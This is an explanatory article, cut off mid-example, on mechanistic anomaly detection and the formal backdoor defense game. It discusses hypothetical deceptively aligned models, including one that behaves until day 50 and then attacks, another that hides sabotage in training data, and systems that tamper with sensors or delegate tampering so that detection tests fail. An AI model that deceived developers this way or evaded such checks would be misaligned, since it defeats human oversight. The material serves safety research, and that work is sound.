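# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a formal problem: detecting when a model gives its usual output for a different reason

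## The problem: the same output for a different reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a machine-learning model produces its output on a new input in the same way as it does on trusted inputs, even when the output looks normal. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu posed the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making advanced AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers have since formalized one part of the problem, which concerns models that an opponent has secretly altered, as a mathematical game and proved theorems about who wins. The rest of the problem still has no agreed definition.

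*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an image classifier that can answer "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that someone has trained the classifier to respond to. If the checkerboard is on a picture of an airplane, the answer is still correct, so checking the answer against the truth doesn't reveal why the classifier gave it.

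The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory that involves no neural network and no tampering. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime by picking a random number a smaller than n and checking whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. A number with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, meets it by luck, because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. Suppose someone who has only seen the test pass on primes has a computer search for a number that passes and also has some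 rare further property. The search may well return a Carmichael number.

### The common template

Most work on the problem shares a template, which Erik sets out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. It starts with a function, usually a trained neural network, and a distribution D of trusted inputs on which the function's behaviour is assumed to be normal. The detector must then classify each untrusted input as normal or anomalous. The detector's builder has the function and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have some untrusted inputs, but has no labels showing which of those are anomalous. With labels, the task would reduce to ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to classify inputs from labelled examples.

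Keenan and colleagues consider an even harder case, in which the detector has the trained weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) and a small trusted set, but no information about the training data, the training procedure or the kind of anomaly to expect.

The method assumes that certain inputs can be trusted, so "anomalous" means anomalous relative to those inputs. If a bad mechanism already operates on them, the detector will classify it as normal. Detection does not require understanding the flagged mechanism, which separates the task from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can follow. It is enough to detect that a different mechanism is at work, so that someone can investigate or shut the model down and retrain it. The Alignment Research Center concedes that this may be inadequate when even a brief shutdown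 would be catastrophic, or when nobody can judge the flagged case.

### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

Ordinary anomaly detection works on measurements. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu gives the example of a factory that measures its widgets and doesn't sell any that are several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Applied to a model's inputs, the same approach would flag those that look unlike the trusted ones, and it would produce both false positives and false negatives.

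Suppose a model has learned to add. Two numbers larger than any in its training data are an unusual input, but Xu would not want an alarm if the model adds them with its usual algorithm. Now suppose an AI system checks the date before it acts, behaves well before day 50, and tries to kill people from then on. Its developers train it only up to day 40. The request on day 50 may be as ordinary as the one on day 49, but the system handles it quite differently.

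To catch this without knowing what the system is about to do, Xu proposes asking for an argument that explains why the system behaves well in training. Any adequate argument has to include the step "the check always finds a day before 50". On day 50 that step is false, so the argument no longer applies. Filan objects that the system could equally be described as following a single plan all along, which is to behave until day 50 and then attack. Under that description, the mechanism never changes. Xu responds by proposing to flag anything that stayed constant in training and now takes a new value, but acknowledges that a system trained only on dates before 2024 would then set off a false alarm on 1 January 2024.

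Xu thinks this drawback is tolerable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a mechanism appears in none of a million trusted samples, it probably operates on no more than about one in a million inputs, so it will seldom cause a false alarm, and more data will make such alarms rarer still. But this reasoning covers only one mechanism at a time. If normal behaviour draws on a huge number of rare mechanisms, a new input has a fair chance of using one that the sample missed. The estimate also doesn't hold when the distribution of inputs shifts, as it did at New Year.

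### Where the question came from

The problem grew out of one posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which considers a model that predicts what cameras will record if a machine carries out some sequence of actions. The running example is a diamond in a guarded vault. A planner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people, but some actions produce good footage by interfering with the cameras. A model that predicts the footage correctly in such a case must somehow have taken the interference into account, and in that sense it knows something that it does not report.

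Christiano and colleagues explain why training the model to answer questions, using only cases where people are sure of the answer, might not solve this problem. The model could translate what it has inferred about the world into an answer, or it could give whatever answer a human would reach from watching the footage. Both methods give the same answers on the training cases, so the training data give no reason to expect the first. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this difficulty by looking for a sign that the good-looking footage came about in some other way than it does on trusted inputs, which doesn't require a truthful answer from the model.

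A second motive was deceptive alignment, a term that Evan Hubinger and co-authors introduced in 2019 for the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained, and badly otherwise. Tests that resemble training will not expose such a model, because it behaves well in them too. But at some point the model has to distinguish its new situation from training, and a detector that examines its computation might catch that step.

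Nobody can reliably produce deceptively aligned models to study, so researchers study backdoors, which they can make. A backdoor is a change to a function that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost exactly as before on the rest. The checkerboard picture is a trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a model that is well behaved everywhere, the altered function to a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger to a situation in which the deceptively aligned model stops cooperating.

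### Why the problem has an opponent in it

The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment is odd because it treats training as an attacker. Somebody inserts a backdoor on purpose, whereas deceptive alignment, if it happens, results from ordinary training.

This pessimism is deliberate, and the argument for it goes back to the 2021 work on latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that a method which works on AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They therefore wanted methods that work whatever a model has learned. They organised their research as a contest between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. Even if the case is unlikely, the builder has to start again as long as it is coherent. They also expected this to be quicker than working with real systems,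 because a simple case on paper can rule out a bad idea in an afternoon.

For backdoors, the same attitude means that the defender must commit to a detection method first, and the attacker, who knows the method, then decides how to alter the model. A detector that catches every backdoor in an existing collection may have succeeded only because nobody designed those backdoors to evade it. When the attacker chooses second, the detector has to work on every model the attacker could build.

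An attacker with no restrictions always wins the formal game, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The game restricts the attacker by choosing the trigger at random. In deceptive alignment, the occasion for bad behaviour would depend on the model's own reasoning, so a defence that wins the game could still fail against deceptive alignment. A defeat is also inconclusive, because it shows that a model that beats the defence exists, but not whether training would ever produce one.

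The Alignment Research Center hoped to show that an efficient procedure can always tell two sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart, and knew of no clear counterexample. Primes and Carmichael numbers, which the Fermat test usually can't tell apart, are not a counterexample, because better tests, such as Miller-Rabin, separate them quickly. But people had the Fermat test long before those tests, and nobody knows an automatic way to derive a stronger test from it. In its post, the Center put the chance that some suitable formal version of its claim is true at about 20%.

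### Terms for the formal game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the contest between a backdoor attacker and a defender. Inputs are strings of n bits, and functions return 0 or 1. The original function and the altered one must both come from a set called the function class. The defender has a complete description of the function, not just the ability to query it.

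In run-time detection, the defender also sees the suspect input and judges it together with the model, rather than judging the model alone. This matters because Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, how to plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone.

A very small function class makes the difference plain. Take the functions that equal 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. Let the original equal 1 only at the string a, and let the attacker replace it with the function that equals 1 only at b. The two disagree on exactly two inputs out of 2ⁿ. For n = 20 that is two in 1,048,576, and a few thousand random tests will almost certainly miss both. A defender who sees only the altered function has nothing to go on, since a function with its 1 at b is as legitimate a member of the class as one with its 1 at a. Give the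 defender the input b as well and the position changes completely. The function returns 1 on this very input, which for a uniformly random input would happen once in 2ⁿ times, so the defender should raise the alarm. (The inference relies on the attacker having settled on the original function before chance picked the trigger, and the rules of the game guarantee that.)

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a function class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The single-point functions have VC dimension 1, because the class can produce a 0 or a 1 on any one input but can never produce a 1 on two inputs at once. The class of all functions on n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center.

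An algorithm counts as fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while going through all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs would take about 10³⁰ steps.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning from examples. A learner receives random inputs from D, each with the value that an unknown function in the class takes on it, and must output a hypothesis that approximates the function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. A class is PAC learnable if some learner can do this for every D, every function in the class, and every positive ε and δ. It is efficiently PAC learnable if the learner also runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and outputs a hypothesis that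 is quick to evaluate.

The single-point functions are easy to learn in this sense. If an example has the value 1, it is the special point, and the learner outputs the function with that point. Otherwise, the learner outputs the all-zero function. For an error of at most 1% with probability 95%, 300 examples are enough, regardless of the length of the strings. If the special point has a probability above 1% under D, then 300 draws all miss it less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049). If its probability is 1% or lower, the all-zero function is already accurate enough.

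These terms let Christiano and colleagues define exactly what it means for a function class to be defendable against backdoors, and prove which classes are. Nobody has done the same for mechanistic anomaly detection in general. Erik calls finding a definition of "anomalous mechanisms" arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the Center has mostly set it aside while it works on why models perform well. The general problem is therefore only partly formalised, and a theorem about the backdoor game is relevant to it only as far as the analogy holds.

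## The diamond in the vault: the first formal statement

Christiano and Xu's 2022 statement, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from a function f that takes an input and returns a real number. In the diamond example, f consists of a model that predicts what the cameras will record and a check that returns 1 if the predicted footage shows the diamond in its place and 0 if it doesn't. On the trusted distribution D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] is due to the reasons that explain why f varies on D, and how much is due to new ones.

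If the diamond looks safe on 80% of trusted inputs, then E[f] is 0.8. On a new input where it looks safe, the difference is 0.2, whether the model predicts a quiet night or a doctored video feed. Identifying where the 0.2 comes from requires an explanation of f, and "explanation" is the term in the statement that nobody has defined.

The Center informally describes an explanation as an account of why this particular computation, run on inputs from D, gives this pattern of outputs. The account may refer only to the weights and the inputs, so it can't appeal to the fact that developers trained the model to match reality. The model's steady images of a diamond need explaining because each image is an arrangement of millions of pixels, several cameras have to show the same stone from different angles, and the stone has to stay the same from frame to frame. A crude model might produce these images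 by representing objects directly and treating them as persistent. A model that simulates physics might not represent objects separately, and might instead produce the steady image by simulating photons bouncing off atoms that hold together. Nobody expects to prove that the weights of such a model yield steady images, so the Center is looking for something weaker than a proof, which it hopes to compute from the weights.

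Suppose the normal explanation for the footage is that the diamond's atoms hold together from one frame to the next and the cameras collect photons from them. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the original atoms are gone. Tampering with the cameras also breaks the explanation, since they no longer collect those photons. Even a replica that is exact to the last atom doesn't fit. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement. The Center suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason. If somebody did, the Center finds it plausible to define that as not stealing.

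### Checking an explanation against one input

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a case small enough to follow completely. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by fixed rules at every step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its own cell is alive, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. In the example, this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

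A model might reproduce these readings by filling a grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and running the rules. An explanation that treats every cell as independent predicts no surplus. A better explanation adds that the five cells of a glider occasionally appear by chance and that nothing blocks the glider. The five cells appear with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, so this explanation predicts the A-then-B pattern on about 0.004% of steps. That is less than half the true rate, but it accounts for most of the gap in order of magnitude.

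The explanation covers a new instance of the pattern if a glider formed and travelled undisturbed from A to B. If one glider hit A and another hit B at just the right moment, the readings would be identical, but the explanation wouldn't cover them. This is easy to check because the explanation consists of two events that either happened or didn't. ARC is tentatively optimistic that a similar check is possible for explanations in general, but doesn't know how to do it.

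### Sorting reasons by their share

A realistic explanation would contain many reasons, and tampering might well be one of them, because a good predictive model gives tampering some weight even if none occurred in the trusted data. The reasons are also unlabeled. The developers know only that they chose the trusted inputs carefully enough that bad reasons together account for at most a small fraction ε of the cases in which the diamond looks safe.

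The Center bases its test on this fact. In the simplest setting there are N reasons, no two of which operate at once, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if its probabilities add up to at least 1 − ε of the total. Any such set might be the complete list of good reasons. Given a new input x* on which the diamond looks safe, the test finds the plausibly good set that accounts for the least of the effect on x*. If that set fails to account for the effect, the test flags x*.

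Let there be three ways for the diamond to look safe:

- Nobody tries to steal it, with a share of 0.70.
- Someone tries and is unsuccessful because a defence stops the theft, with a share of 0.2995.
- Someone tampers with the cameras, with a share of 0.0005.

If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set must reach 0.999. The first two reasons reach 0.9995 without tampering, so they form a plausibly good set. This set accounts for nothing on an input where someone tampers, so the test flags that input. Without the stopped thefts, a set reaches at most 0.7005. Every plausibly good set therefore contains them, and a stopped theft passes the test. The test separates the two cases without needing labels for either.

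When the reasons never overlap, the test flags any reason whose share of the total is ε or less. This is because some plausibly good set omits reason k exactly when the other reasons still add up to at least 1 − ε of the total, which means p_k is at most ε of the total. The test works only if ε is at least as large as the share of tampering and smaller than the share of every good reason.

The second condition can fail badly. The Center imagines that the steady image results from a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, and that ε is one in a billion. Each kind is then rare enough to leave out, so an ordinary input that depends on kind number 79,927,168 is indistinguishable from tampering. The Center considers such false alarms mild and manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε, and another is to have the AI system propose plans whose reasons occur in the usual proportions. But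 developers can lower ε only if they are sure that the share of bad cases in their trusted data is smaller still. With a billion equally common heuristics, that means fewer than one bad case in a billion.

Real explanations won't be sums of separate terms. For the general case, the Center writes π for the whole explanation and defines a "sub-explanation" as one that keeps some of π's mechanisms and ignores the others. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted inputs. The rest of the test is unchanged.

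### Which parts may be left out

The test's result depends on what counts as a part. An ordinary night on which nobody goes near the diamond still has some accidental feature that only one trusted input in a thousand shares, such as a moth crossing the first camera's view at a certain second. That feature splits the reason "nobody tries", with its share of 0.70, into "nobody tries and there is a moth" (0.0007) and "nobody tries and there is no moth" (0.6993). Without the moth nights, the remaining reasons add up to 0.9993, which is still above 0.999. They therefore form a plausibly good set that doesn't account for this harmless night, so the test flags it. Every input has some rare feature, so the test would flag every input.

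ARC therefore wants removing part of an explanation to be like dropping a term from a sum, not like training a classifier that can single out arbitrary cases. It has two ideas for enforcing this. The argument "there is no moth and nobody tries, so the diamond stays" never uses the absence of a moth, so one could rule that it also covers nights with a moth. Alternatively, one could fix one explanation at the start and consider only its subsets. If that explanation doesn't mention moths, no subset will. ARC finds both ideas plausible but has not turned either into a definition. An older plan was to look for the simplest explanation that covers most of the trusted behaviour, in the hope that it would omit tampering, but ARC doesn't think this always works.

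Settling on one explanation in advance still leaves a choice about how to divide it. In the example above, a list with only two entries, "the diamond is really there" (0.9995) and "someone tampers" (0.0005), would have been just as accurate. Both lists happen to lead to the same verdicts with these shares, but with other shares they might not.

### A new way to stop a thief

Suppose ε is still 0.001 but thieves rarely visit the vault, so the three shares are 0.9987 for no attempt, 0.0008 for a stopped theft and 0.0005 for tampering.

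| Reasons kept | Sum with frequent thefts | Sum with rare thefts |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, stopped theft | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.7005 | 0.9992 |
| Stopped theft, tampering | 0.3000 | 0.0013 |
| No attempt only | 0.7000 | 0.9987 |

The test still flags tampering, but now it also flags a stopped theft, because "no attempt" and "tampering" together reach 0.9992. That set includes the one bad reason and omits a good one, but the shares don't show which reasons are good. Lowering ε to 0.0006 would fix this example. It would not help if stopped thefts were rarer than tampering, and a defence that never occurred on D has a share of zero, so the test would flag it for any ε. Merging "no attempt" and the stopped theft into one reason, "the diamond is really there", would also work, but it requires already knowing that the two belong together.

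The Center concedes in its original post that anomaly detection may "work too well" and treat a creative new defence with as much suspicion as tampering. Suppose the trusted data contains no nanobots. A robber then releases a swarm of them to carry off the diamond, and the AI system guarding it builds its own swarm, which shoots down the attackers so that the diamond drops back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason, and it is hard to see how any boundary could class this event as normal and a hacked camera as anomalous. It is also unclear how strange an event has to be to cause an alarm. Perhaps only something as outlandish as nanobots would cause one, or perhaps an unfamiliar drill would be enough. There is no way to find out without a working algorithm.

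In the interview with Filan, the new situation is that the devil will take the diamond unless the guarding system wins a game of chess. Xu admits that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls. One response is to exclude the system that thinks up plans and test only the path from a proposed action, through the prediction of its consequences, to the diamond's appearance on camera. Thinking about chess would then no longer count as an anomaly, but keeping the diamond in the vault by winning at chess still would, because that step is on the path.

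The Center thinks the test would be useful even with this defect. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still perform far better than people, depending on how its reasoning is organised. And if the only goal is to catch a model that acts against its developers, flagging everything unfamiliar may be acceptable. But the original purpose was to tell real safety from faked safety in situations nobody has seen before, and the test can't do that unless someone repairs the defect.

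### Repair by a second sensor

Xu describes the aim of the repair as ensuring that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, while allowing it to be there for any reason. This can't be expressed with a single sensor, because the thief's decision, the defence, the diamond's presence and the lit pixels all lie along one causal chain, and nothing marks which link matters. So the Center adds a pressure plate under the diamond and looks for the last point that the causal histories of the two readings have in common. Both histories pass through the diamond's presence if nobody tries to steal it or if a defence stops the thief, but not if a robber tampers with the camera and the plate.

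In the version Xu gave Filan, the diamond is present half the time, so the camera and the plate each detect it half the time. If the two sensors were independent, both would be on in a quarter of cases, but both are on in half. Any explanation of the trusted data has to account for this correlation, and the main reason for it is that a diamond, when present, switches on both sensors. Both sensors may also go wrong at the same time, but this is so rare that an explanation can leave it out and still account for 99.9% of the behaviour on D.

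The revised test looks for sets of parts that explain at least 1 − ε of the joint readings on D, and that also explain why the camera is on for x* and why the plate is on for x*. It flags x* if at least one such set does not explain why both are on together for x*.

Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three build a wall that stops a robber, though no robber appeared in training. The fourth lever switches on one sensor directly, and the fifth switches on the other. A search for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will find the last two levers, which cost two dollars, rather than the wall, which costs three. The original test flags both plans as new, but the revised test does not flag the wall. To explain either reading on x* when the wall is built, a set has to include the fact that the wall keeps the diamond in place. To explain the trusted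 data, it has to include the fact that a diamond in place turns on both sensors. Together, these two facts imply the joint reading. For the last two levers, a set can include each lever's effect on its own sensor but omit the coincidence of two false readings, which hardly ever occurred in training.

This requires an explanation that can account for A and for B without accounting for "A and B". Xu agrees that this sounds absurd. It makes sense only if joint effects are separate entries in the explanation, and nobody has to draw the conclusions that follow from the existing entries. ARC raises a related difficulty. Correlation is a property of many cases, so it is unclear what it means for two sensors to be correlated on a single input. Xu gets around this by asking about the reading "both on". ARC believes it can make sense of the idea for one particular way of computing explanations, but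 is not sure that the repair works beyond that.

Filan points out another way the method could fail. If a capable system has the goal of making the diamond appear to be there, and usually achieves its goals, then that goal is a common cause of both readings. Xu replies that an explanation must be more detailed, because the goal produces the readings only if the system also interferes with each sensor. But Xu also finds this case confusing, because it casts doubt on the trusted data. If the system was always trying to make the diamond appear safe, the developers need some way to know that it did so in training by actually keeping the diamond safe. They might compare the system with an untrained version of itself, which acts at random and couldn't deceive two sensors at once, and check whether the diamond appears for the same reason in both cases. Xu expects the problem to be simpler for a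 model that only makes predictions.

A good fake again raises the question of how to divide an explanation. If a forgery has the right look and the right weight, a single object produces both readings. The test flags the forgery if the common cause in the explanation is "the diamond", but not if it is merely "an object with this look and this weight". ARC discusses the same issue using strawberries, and wants to trace their shared properties back to their normal origin. Strawberries are red, sweet and seeded because they grow from strawberry plants, so an atom-by-atom copy would not count as a strawberry. ARC's author at first thought this was a mistake in the method, but later came to think it exactly right. A system told to move a person should not be free to kill the person and assemble a perfect copy at the destination. But the stricter the demand for a normal origin, the closer the test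 comes to rejecting unfamiliar causes in general, which is the fault the second sensor was supposed to fix.

Improvements to the sensors also cause problems. If the guarding system makes the cameras more reliable or the people watching them more alert, it changes the correlations the test depends on. Xu suggests making such changes slowly. When someone adds a sixth camera to five existing ones, the test ignores it until the developers have used the first five to collect new trusted data that include the sixth.

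### Repair by half-finished tampering

A later proposal relies on the fact that partly completed tampering can leave the cameras showing inconsistent pictures. Suppose a system protects the diamond honestly through a long series of actions, and someone deletes half of them. Perhaps the door is now unlocked and the thief gets in, but all the cameras show an empty vault. Now suppose the system has let the diamond be taken and doctored two cameras. If the deletion removes the work on only one of them, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty stand. The proposal uses the predictive model to work out what the cameras would show if only some of the planned actions took place, and flags the plan if any selection gives an inconsistent picture. This test doesn't depend on whether the plan is familiar, so the guardian with the nanobots could pass.

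A plan with 30 steps has 2³⁰ selections, or about a billion, and the number doubles with each further step. An efficient search might not need to try them all. A more serious difficulty is that the system can delegate. If it hires people or builds another AI system to doctor the cameras, then deleting some of its own actions leaves the helpers doctoring either both cameras or neither, and the picture is consistent in both cases. One possible solution is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the helpers doctor the first camera" and "the helpers doctor the second", and removing one of these does produce a contradiction. But the explanation of an honest defence includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and it is unclear what the cameras should show if that is deleted.

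The Alignment Research Center argues that it is too early to give up on a method because of delegation. The helper must itself act deliberately to tamper with the sensors. If a method can recognise tampering when there are no helpers, developers might be able to extend it to the helpers' actions. They can also watch closely for signs that a system is delegating. The Center accepts that it will have to deal with delegation eventually.

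The Center has no comparable answer for a thief who tampers with the cameras. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and doctor every camera, and an honest system protects both the diamond and the cameras. If half of the system's actions are deleted, it protects only half of the cameras. The robber doctors the others, the cameras show different pictures, and the test flags a system that did nothing wrong. The Center acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution. It also has no procedure for deleting parts of an explanation, so the proposal remains an observation about tampering that might one day become a test.

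### A model that always acts for the same reason

The statement was also meant to cover deceptive alignment, where "the usual reason" is hard to define. A model might always do whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, which means behaving well in training and later betraying its developers. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include seeking power, the betrayal happens for the usual reason. If it is narrow enough to exclude the betrayal, it may also exclude many harmless new cases. Filan's objection to the day-50 example, that the system follows one plan from beginning to end, is a version of this problem.

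The Center's original post gives a more precise reply than Xu gave to Filan, and it relies on the statement being about variation in f. Suppose a model's job is to predict videos, but it aims to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. In training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Its outputs then vary between inputs because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to report those beliefs honestly stays the same. Later it starts to give false answers that help a robot rebellion, and its outputs vary because different lies serve its purpose on different inputs. The same parts of the model and the same ultimate aim are at work in both periods, but its beliefs about the videos, not its aim, explained the variation on D.

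This reply is good, but it requires an explanation that separates what the model believes from its decision to be honest, and trusted data that are free of betrayal. Suppose the model committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, and these make up 0.002 of the trusted cases. With ε at 0.001, the other reasons add up to only 0.998, short of the required 0.999, so every plausibly good set has to include sabotage, and the test lets later sabotage of the same kind pass. Developers would have to assemble data varied enough to cover ordinary use and clean enough to contain almost no misbehaviour by a model that is trying to hide it.

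Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that none of this would work, but that if it worked for familiar inputs, it would probably work for unfamiliar ones too. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had just returned as the Center's executive director, still expects explanations of observed regularities to help developers train models on their causes. Christiano says the Center has spent little time on this recently because finding the explanations is probably the harder part.

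### A definition for known variables

Dividing an explanation into parts is no longer difficult if someone supplies the parts. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and give each variable a true state and a recorded reading. A measurement anomaly replaces only the reading, so nothing else changes. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the process that produces the true state, so the effects spread to whatever that state influences. (Here "mechanism" refers to the process behind the data, not to a model's computation.) In records of New York taxi rides, their method finds a trip of 9.4 miles that took 0.2 minutes and cost $2.50, where only the distance can be wrong, and a short trip with a fare of $52, which turns out to be the flat rate for Kennedy airport. These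 definitions make the distinction between a doctored camera and a new defence exact, but they rely on strong assumptions. Someone must know the graph or learn it from data, no hidden factor may influence two of the variables, and no reading may influence anything else. A guard that acts on what the cameras show violates the last condition. Suhr and colleagues also find that if a variable has no effects on others and the replaced values look alike, even unlimited data cannot separate the two kinds of anomaly. The method favours explanations with few failures, so if a thief doctored every sensor to match an ordinary night, it would find nothing wrong. The most important limitation is that its variables are columns in a table, such as distance, time and fare, whereas a trained network has millions of internal numbers with no labels to show which of them represent the diamond being there.

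## The backdoor game with a randomly chosen trigger

The general statement of the problem is hard to make precise because it relies on the word "explanation". The game that Christiano and colleagues defined in 2024 avoids the word. It starts with an original function, and an output counts as anomalous if the original would have given the opposite one. This changes the problem, because the worry in the vault example is an output that looks right but has an unusual cause, while in the game the altered function's output on the trigger is wrong by the standard of the original. The defender's task is difficult because they don't have the original for comparison.

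### The moves

Both players know the function class F. The defender commits to a detection method, and play then runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the method, chooses a distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses an altered function f* from F.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

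The altered function f* is ε-valid if it differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*). The defender wins by accepting the original or by rejecting the altered function. If the defender receives an altered function that is not ε-valid, the defender wins with either answer.

The defender receives a pair (f′, x′) and the output f′(x′). The description of f′ is complete, such as the weights of a network or the wiring of a circuit. The defender also knows ε and can draw random examples from D, each labelled with the value of f′. If f′ is the altered function, these labels agree with the original function on all but a fraction ε of inputs, and the defender has no other access to the original.

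A class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so only a confidence above 1/2 means anything. With δ = 0.05, the rate of false alarms on f and the rate of misses on f* may add up to at most 0.10, since each case comes up half the time. In symbols, the definition is:

∃ method ∀ D ∀ f ∈ F: E over x* ∼ D [ min over f* ∈ F of P(the method wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ

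The attacker is only a way of talking about the "for all" and the "min", not a program. It has unlimited computing time even in the version of the game where the defender must be fast.

The method comes before f and D in the order of quantifiers, so a single method has to work for every f in F and every D, and it has to infer from f′ alone what f would have output. If the method could depend on f, it could have f built in, compute f(x′), and reject exactly when f′(x′) was different, which would win every time for any class F.

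### What the rules are for

Before the game was defined, the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post proposed a task for experiments on real networks, which it called backdoor attack detection. An attacker trains a model to perform well on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The detector must recognise inputs on which the output is large because of the backdoor. The Center suggested making the task hard by having the defender commit to an algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. It thought that if the defender reliably won, this would be meaningful evidence that people can tell mechanisms inside a model apart.

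The 2024 game keeps this order but removes the training. Its attacker has a great deal of power because they can choose any function in the class. An attacker who corrupts training data never chooses the function directly, as Kaneko notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

In both versions the defender judges a particular input. Christiano and colleagues chose run-time detection because of the undetectable backdoors described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The 2022 post had already contrasted its task with the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which contestants had to say whether a given model contained a backdoor. The post predicted that recognising an attack would be "radically easier". Run-time detection is also enough for many practical purposes. A developer who screens every input in effect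 adds a filter to the model, and if the attacker gets only one chance to tamper, nobody makes further changes after the filter is added.

Since x and x* both come from D, the input alone carries no information about which of the two it is. A detector that looks only at how unusual the input is, as ordinary anomaly detection does, wins exactly half the time against an attacker who always finds an ε-valid function. The game covers the easier of the two cases Xu described to Filan, in which new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. It does not cover the harder case, in which the input distribution changes.

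The game never pairs the altered function with an ordinary input. Winning only requires telling a normal pair from a triggered one, so a method that could recognise altered functions would win by rejecting them on every input, without finding the trigger. In use, that method would raise the alarm on every input, even though the model almost never misbehaves.

The limit ε can make an attack impossible. The altered function has to differ from f at x*, so if x* alone has a probability above ε under D, no ε-valid function exists. If D is uniform over eight strings, for example, each has probability 0.125, so an attacker limited to ε = 0.1 can never succeed. An attack can also be impossible because of the class F. If F contains only the function that is always 0 and the function that is always 1, the two disagree everywhere, so a defender who always accepts wins every game for any ε below 1. To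 have a chance, the attacker needs a distribution spread over many inputs and a class in which some functions nearly agree.

Allowing the attacker to choose f and D is a worst-case assumption. The Alignment Research Center points out that little can be assumed about what a well-behaved model looks like, although nobody would design one to be hard to defend. Restricting outputs to 0 and 1 amounts to reading a model's answer one bit at a time. This allows the VC dimension to be used, and the Center doesn't think the restriction makes a fundamental difference. For functions with numerical outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest requiring that the average squared difference between f and f* be at most ε and that the two differ by at least 1 on the trigger.

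### Why chance picks the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could find two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender could not tell from the functions themselves which one was the original. To make detection possible, the game breaks this symmetry by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original function.

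The single-point functions, which equal 1 at one string and 0 everywhere else, show why the place matters. Suppose the strings have three bits, D is uniform, and ε is 1/4. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly two of the eight strings, so they always meet the limit on disagreement.

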